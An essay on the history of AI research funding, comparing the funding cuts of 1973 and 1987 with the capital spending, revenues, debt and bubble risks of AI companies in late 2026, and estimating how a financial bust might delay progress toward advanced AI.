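ASCI Red, which Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories to simulate nuclear weapons, was the fastest computer in the world in 1997. It could perform about a trillion operations a second. AlexNet could therefore have been trained 15 years earlier, but only on a machine that no AI group could have borrowed for long. Researchers would also have needed to train the network many times to find settings that worked.

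Between 1997 and 2012, the price of the equipment for a one-week run fell by a factor of about 50,000. If the price fell at a steady rate, it would have been about $1.4 million in 2002 and $37,000 in 2007. A university group could have paid the 2007 price from an ordinary grant. The 2002 price would have required a sponsor like DARPA, although a group willing to wait ten weeks for each result could have used a tenth of the equipment.

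The lack of labelled pictures was a separate obstacle. ImageNet's organisers first published their collection in 2009. They had found the photographs on the web and paid large numbers of people over the internet to label them, which would have been much harder even ten years earlier. Given the limits on both computers and data, a well-funded group might have produced something like AlexNet around 2005 to 2007, so better funding in the 1990s could have brought the result forward by perhaps five to seven years, but almost certainly not by twenty.

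Neural networks might have had more to gain in speech, where researchers already had large collections of recordings. In 2009 Hinton began a summer project at Microsoft to apply neural networks to transcription. Haigh, drawing on the journalist Cade Metz, writes that Hinton and two students took only months to match a system the company had spent more than a decade developing. Such quick progress by three people suggests that neglect had caused some of the delay. But they used graphics cards, which had only recently become practical for such work, so the same project might have failed in 1999.

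### Published judgements of the delay

Writers on AI forecasting have studied this history mainly to learn whether experts' predictions can be trusted, not to measure the effect of funding. Muehlhauser read or skimmed several histories and checked many predictions against their original sources, but he left changes in funding for others to investigate and gave no estimate of the years lost. His reading does support the limited conclusion that lack of money was not the only reason researchers' early schedules failed, since most of them had realised by the early to mid-1970s that human-level AI would be very hard.

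In a companion study of when advanced AI might arrive, Muehlhauser (2016) argued that it is easier to forecast what machines will be able to do than how they will do it, because the economic incentives mostly concern the results. His example was how much computing a given sum will buy. The predictions he examined included only three forecasts of human-level AI made from 1971 to 1992, two by Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three relied on a similar trend, extending the growth of computing power until it matched an estimate of the brain's. Such forecasts do not depend on research funding, which corresponds to the first row of the illustrative table.

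The National Research Council called federal funding critical to new fields because governments can support risky research for a long time, and AI's goals had taken much longer to reach than anyone expected. It also thought funders should support competing approaches, since nobody could have predicted that statistical methods would prevail in speech recognition. The case for supporting competing approaches has better evidence, because IBM's speech group and the neural network researchers both succeeded outside the mainstream. The case for federal funding relies heavily on interviews with the heads of laboratories that had depended on government money, and the council did not estimate what would have happened without that money.

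McCarthy, who had depended on ARPA for most of his career, thought AI lacked conceptual breakthroughs more than money. He told a reporter in 1977 that it needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. He guessed that it would take between five and 500 years. If he was right, the most harmful cuts were the small ones that drove away a few people with unusual ideas, and these cuts would barely show up in any budget.

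## How the funding of AI in 2026 differs from that of the earlier periods

Governments paid for most AI research in 1973, when the SRC published Lighthill's report, and in 1987, when LMI went bankrupt. In late 2026 most of the money comes from large technology companies, investors, lenders and paying customers. Haigh lists this among the main differences between the two eras in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, the last of his columns on the history of AI. He also notes that AI still needs the fastest computers available. The table compares late 2026 with the two earlier years.

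| | 1973 | 1987 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | ARPA; the SRC in Britain | DARPA and other agencies for research; companies and investors for products | Technology companies, investors, lenders and users |
| How many payers | One dominant funder in each country | One dominant research funder, dozens of corporate buyers | Five very large spenders, thousands of large customers |
| Scale | No reliable total; $3 million a year for ARPA's speech programme | $257 million from the US government | Up to $828 billion of capital spending by five companies |
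| Revenue from users | Almost none | About $88 million for American expert-system vendors in 1988 | $27 billion in three months for Anthropic and OpenAI |
| What research needs | Time on a large shared computer | A workstation | A data centre for the most advanced models, one computer for small ones |
| Hardware | General-purpose | Lisp machines, losing to general-purpose workstations | Chips descended from graphics cards, now bought mainly for AI |
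| Do the methods deliver? | On small test problems | In narrow subjects, with costly upkeep | On a wide range of tasks, with uncertain profits |

Haigh traced the weakness of early AI to its concentration in a few laboratories, its dependence on costly computers and its lack of anything to sell. Only the lack of products has clearly ended. A few companies train the most advanced models, on equipment that no university could afford, so AI in 2026 is closer to the AI of 1973 than to that of 1987 in its concentration and its dependence on costly computers.

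### Capital spending and research grants

*Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, October 2026) added up what five companies planned to spend that year on data centres, chips and other infrastructure. Amazon expected to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX, which includes the AI company xAI, up to $88 billion. The total of $828 billion approaches the roughly $1 trillion the United States spends on defence. Federal funding for AI research in 1988 was $274 million, or close to $0.8 billion in 2026 dollars, so the five companies' total is about a thousand times as large.

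That ratio greatly exaggerates the growth of research. A grant in 1988 paid for a year or so of salaries and equipment, while capital spending buys buildings and chips that last for several years and are used much of the time to serve customers. The five totals presumably also include some of Amazon's warehouses and SpaceX's rockets. And the 1988 figure leaves out what IBM and other companies spent on their own research.

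The rest of the economy now has much more at stake in AI. Federal AI funding in 1988 came to about 0.005% of American GDP. Capital spending by four technology giants has reached 2.44% of GDP, according to Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a Chinese study of 914 AI companies from the Lisp machine makers onwards. When the expert-system vendors failed, few people outside the industry had reason to notice. The economist Paul Krugman argues in *After the Bubble Bursts* that if AI is a bubble, its end will almost surely cause a recession and several years of high unemployment. Governments would then collect less tax and could find it harder to replace private research money.

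### Revenue from users

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the three months to September 2026, about 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). OpenAI's was $10 billion, according to Dagens PS's *Open AI missar målen*. After inflation, their combined revenue for those three months was more than 50 times that of Symbolics and all the American expert-system vendors for the whole of 1988.

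The customers also behave differently. Inference's early buyers mostly tried its expert-system software once and moved on. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers who had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) adds that the company's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as before. People who are just curious about a product don't usually increase their spending that much. But some of these customers are probably start-ups spending their investors' money, and they would cut back in a bust.

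More than a billion people now use AI products. ChatGPT had 910 million monthly users by mid-December 2025 and Google's Gemini had 345 million, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI faces a make-or-break year in 2026*. Neither Lighthill nor Heilmeier had to consider what the public would lose if a programme ended. A company that stopped all its AI work today would give up a large business, so it has a strong reason to keep at least the products running.

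In 2026, users cover a large part of the cost of AI, but investors and lenders still pay for much of the expansion. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue. Anthropic's operating loss was $567 million, and most of its much larger net loss came from accounting changes after the company's valuation rose. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal target. Annualized revenue projects revenue from a recent period over a full year, and companies calculate it in different ways.

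### Many investors with similar reasons

Research survived the earlier cuts largely because other sponsors, such as IBM and the Office of Naval Research, had their own reasons to fund it that did not depend on believing in expert systems. AI has far more investors in 2026, but many depend on the same forecast that demand for AI will grow fast enough to pay for the data centres.

Their finances have also begun to weaken together. Quiroz-Gutierrez found that four of the five big spenders, all except Microsoft, had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, meaning their capital spending exceeded the cash their businesses produced. Milliken and Seers reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the largest data-centre companies were on course to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing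 Poses Threat* (2026) puts this total at more than twice the 2025 amount and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

Debt on this scale is new in the history of AI funding. Universities did not have to repay DARPA grants, and the investors who lost money on the Carnegie Group had bought shares, so they could not demand their money back on a fixed date. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread to others.

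Funding is "circular" when suppliers finance their own customers. *Dot-Com lessons for the AI bubble* (Onwurah, 2026) gives the example of Microsoft, which has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and also sells it computing. This happened on a smaller scale in the 1980s, when General Motors and Procter & Gamble were both shareholders and customers of Teknowledge. Chi Onwurah, a British politician and former telecoms engineer, thinks the better precedent is the telecoms crash around 2000, in which she lost her job. Equipment makers lent network companies the money to buy their products, and both collapsed when the networks could not find enough paying users. Nortel and Lucent, two of the equipment makers, lost about 99% of their market value.

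The companies that train the leading models have also promised to spend far more than they earn. Anthropic has about $895 billion in commitments, mostly for computing, and half of the total falls due before December 2030. OpenAI has committed to spending around $750 billion by the end of the decade, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Each sum is more than ten times the company's current yearly revenue. Symbolics owed little by comparison, which is partly why it was able to shrink for years before it ran out of money.

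Huxiu's account of the history is more reassuring. It reports that private investment in AI as a whole never fell by half for long, because investors moved their money to the next idea when a fashionable one failed. Funding for single ideas did often collapse, with investment falling 86% in two years for office-automation AI and 67% for computer vision. This evidence is useful for the last few decades but less useful for the 1970s, when the money at risk was almost all public. Huxiu itself also points out that the present boom relies much more on corporate cash and debt than on venture capital.

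Competition between countries also makes a complete withdrawal less likely. Ruchir Sharma's October 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs, which Minval Politika's article *Foreign Affairs* reproduces in Russian, describes a race between the United States and China, with many other countries trying to supply it. In the 1970s a single agency could remove most of a subject's American funding by changing its mind. A government that cut back now would do so while a rival continued. But this competition may not be enough to protect funding, since fear of Japan helped the Strategic Computing programme win its budget in 1983 but did not protect it five years later.

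### When a workstation is not enough

After 1987, researchers with unfashionable ideas could continue their research with a workstation. LeCun's digit reader, for example, needed only a Sun workstation that cost about $40,000. By contrast, Haigh reported in 2024 that OpenAI's GPT-4 model cost more than $100 million to train. At the time, companies expected next-generation models to cost more than $1 billion each.

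A reader of Benjamin Todd's newsletter has argued that a bust would slow AI much more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet. AI has improved through rapid growth in computing power and in the number of people looking for better methods, and both kinds of growth depend on rapid growth in investment. By contrast, the internet's main techniques already worked in 2000, and companies could keep adding users without a new discovery every year.

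If funding tightened, AI companies would probably cut research first. In the discussion of *Finance and AI Timelines*, one participant pointed out that OpenAI could improve its profits mainly by cutting research and development, much of which is computing. A company under pressure from lenders can cancel an experiment within days, but it cannot easily abandon a half-built data centre or its paying customers. Total spending on AI could therefore hold up fairly well while the share spent on new ideas shrank. Similarly, when DARPA changed its funding in the 1970s, undirected research suffered even though the leading laboratories kept most of their money.

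A fall in spending would leave companies with the computers they already own. Mint's *AI revenues are growing fast, but not fast enough* (2026) put infrastructure spending by America's biggest technology companies at $450 billion in 2025 and forecast $900 billion for 2026. On those figures, halving the 2026 total would return spending to its 2025 level, and the stock of chips would continue to grow. If bankrupt owners sold their data centres cheaply, researchers might be able to afford more computing than before, as university laboratories did when Sun workstations replaced Lisp machines.

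Much research also needs far less than a data centre. A student can train a network the size of AlexNet at home, and can download a larger trained model to study or adapt. Amazon, for example, released its first open model, Ergo, in December 2026. People working this way would be in much the same position as the neural network researchers of the 1990s, but with better tools. They could invent new methods but would struggle to find out whether those methods still worked at the largest scale.

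### How long a bust might delay advanced AI

Few estimates of the delay exist, and most concern slower growth in computing, whatever the cause. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's computing adds a year to the wait for new equipment. That would postpone the first trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. The effect on models would come later, because a laboratory could keep increasing the size of its training runs fivefold each year for another year or two by taking computing from other uses. But this would leave less for the experiments that lead to better methods.

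*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a different measure, the length of the tasks an AI model can complete, judged by how long they take a person. In its theoretical model, halving the growth rate of computing also halves the growth rate of task length. The paper also estimates that better methods reduce the computing needed for the same result by a factor of about 3.5 each year.

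As a rough calculation, if training runs grow fivefold a year and methods become 3.5 times as efficient, the combined effect grows by a factor of 17.5 a year. Suppose some result is four years away at that pace. If growth in computing then slows so that a fivefold increase takes two years, computing grows by a factor of about 2.24 a year, and the combined effect by only 7.8 if methods keep improving at the same rate. The table shows how long the result would take, depending on whether better methods also need more computing.

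| After the bust, computing | Methods improve as before | Methods slow down with computing |
|---|---|---|
| Grows half as fast | 5.6 years | 8 years |
| Stops growing | 9.1 years | Never |

The estimated delay therefore ranges from about a year and a half to forever, and much of the difference comes from one assumption. The delay can't last forever, because people would still find some improvements with the computers they had. But the left-hand column is too optimistic, since a laboratory needs computing to test new methods and would have fewer people to invent them if it had dismissed staff. The paper's evidence does not settle the matter. It found a steady relationship between training computing and task length within two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, but this shows how computing affects the performance of existing methods, not how quickly researchers discover new ones.

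A slowdown of only a few years would matter less. Halving the growth in computing for two years before it returned to normal would reduce the delay in the table's first row to at most one year if everything slowed together, and to about seven months if methods kept improving. The earlier collapses probably caused a longer delay, of a few years, but the field now moves much faster.

A bust could also result from slow progress instead of causing it. *If an AI financial bubble popped how much would that change* distinguishes a bust in which investors run out of money while the technology is still improving quickly from one in which they leave because it has stopped improving. In the second case, funding and progress would fall together, and historians would find it as hard to say which came first as they do for the 1970s.

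### Old triggers in new forms

Nobody today can damage AI with a single hostile review, as the SRC could. Huxiu counted 58 public warnings of an AI bubble from central banks, international organisations and investment firms in 2025 and 2026, compared with fewer than ten in the previous decade, but spending kept rising. Financial results now influence funding as ALPAC's cost comparisons once did. When the Wall Street Journal reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had missed its revenue target, shares in SoftBank, one of its main backers, fell as much as 10%, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, fell 12%. The effects of bad results can be shorter than those of a hostile review, since share prices can recover in a week, while American agencies stayed away from machine translation for about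 twenty years. They can also be wider, because bad results affect all investors at once, while Lighthill's report mainly affected one country.

Stricter funding terms seem more likely to return, and to some extent they already have. The Week's *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (2026) cites a report that investors are holding back money and want evidence that AI will pay. Haigh observes that IBM and Bell Labs once supported basic research groups much as a university would, while most of today's leading technology companies fund only work directly connected to possible products. Heilmeier would have approved of such terms. Under them, IBM's speech group might still have found a sponsor because it had a product in view, but Hopfield, who wanted to understand the brain, would probably have had to look elsewhere.

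AI chips resemble the Lisp machines of the 1980s less than they appear to. Lisp machines lost to processors with a much larger market, whereas AI chips now have a mass market and can also handle other heavy calculations, such as scientific simulations. A cheaper design could still make existing chips lose value quickly. As in 1987, that would hurt owners and investors and help researchers. But many owners have now borrowed to buy the hardware, and lenders who had counted on the chips as security might refuse to finance new data centres.

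The cost of upkeep is the closest match to the expert-system bust, though it has shifted from the customer to the vendor. DEC and other owners of expert systems each needed specialists to maintain the rules. Today a vendor trains one model for all its customers, who do not have to write down what their experts know. Running costs are high but have fallen relative to revenue. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or 58 cents for each dollar of revenue, down from about $1.48 a year earlier.

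That trend supports the view that current products can pay for themselves, unlike most expert systems outside a few large companies. Haigh was more sceptical in 2024. He gave ChatGPT six altered versions of a well-known probability puzzle, got six wrong answers, and concluded that it was faking its reasoning. He also wrote that few if any companies had shown major savings from generative AI. Both points quickly became outdated. By September 2026, for example, Claude was writing more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code.

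Haigh expects investors to be disappointed even if the technology succeeds, as many were with railways in the 19th century and with Cisco, the network equipment maker that was briefly the world's most valuable company in 2000. Cisco now has higher sales and profits than it did then, but it is no longer among the 50 most valuable companies. Sharma similarly expects an AI bust to cause severe but not permanent damage, and expects the technology to advance after the speculation ends.

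AI companies also have to keep training new models, a kind of maintenance that DEC did not need, because a model that still works well can lose customers to a better one. OpenAI's sales surged after it released GPT-6 in September 2026 and stalled after the weaker reception of GPT-6.2. A vendor that saved money by training fewer new models might lose the revenue it was counting on to pay its debts.
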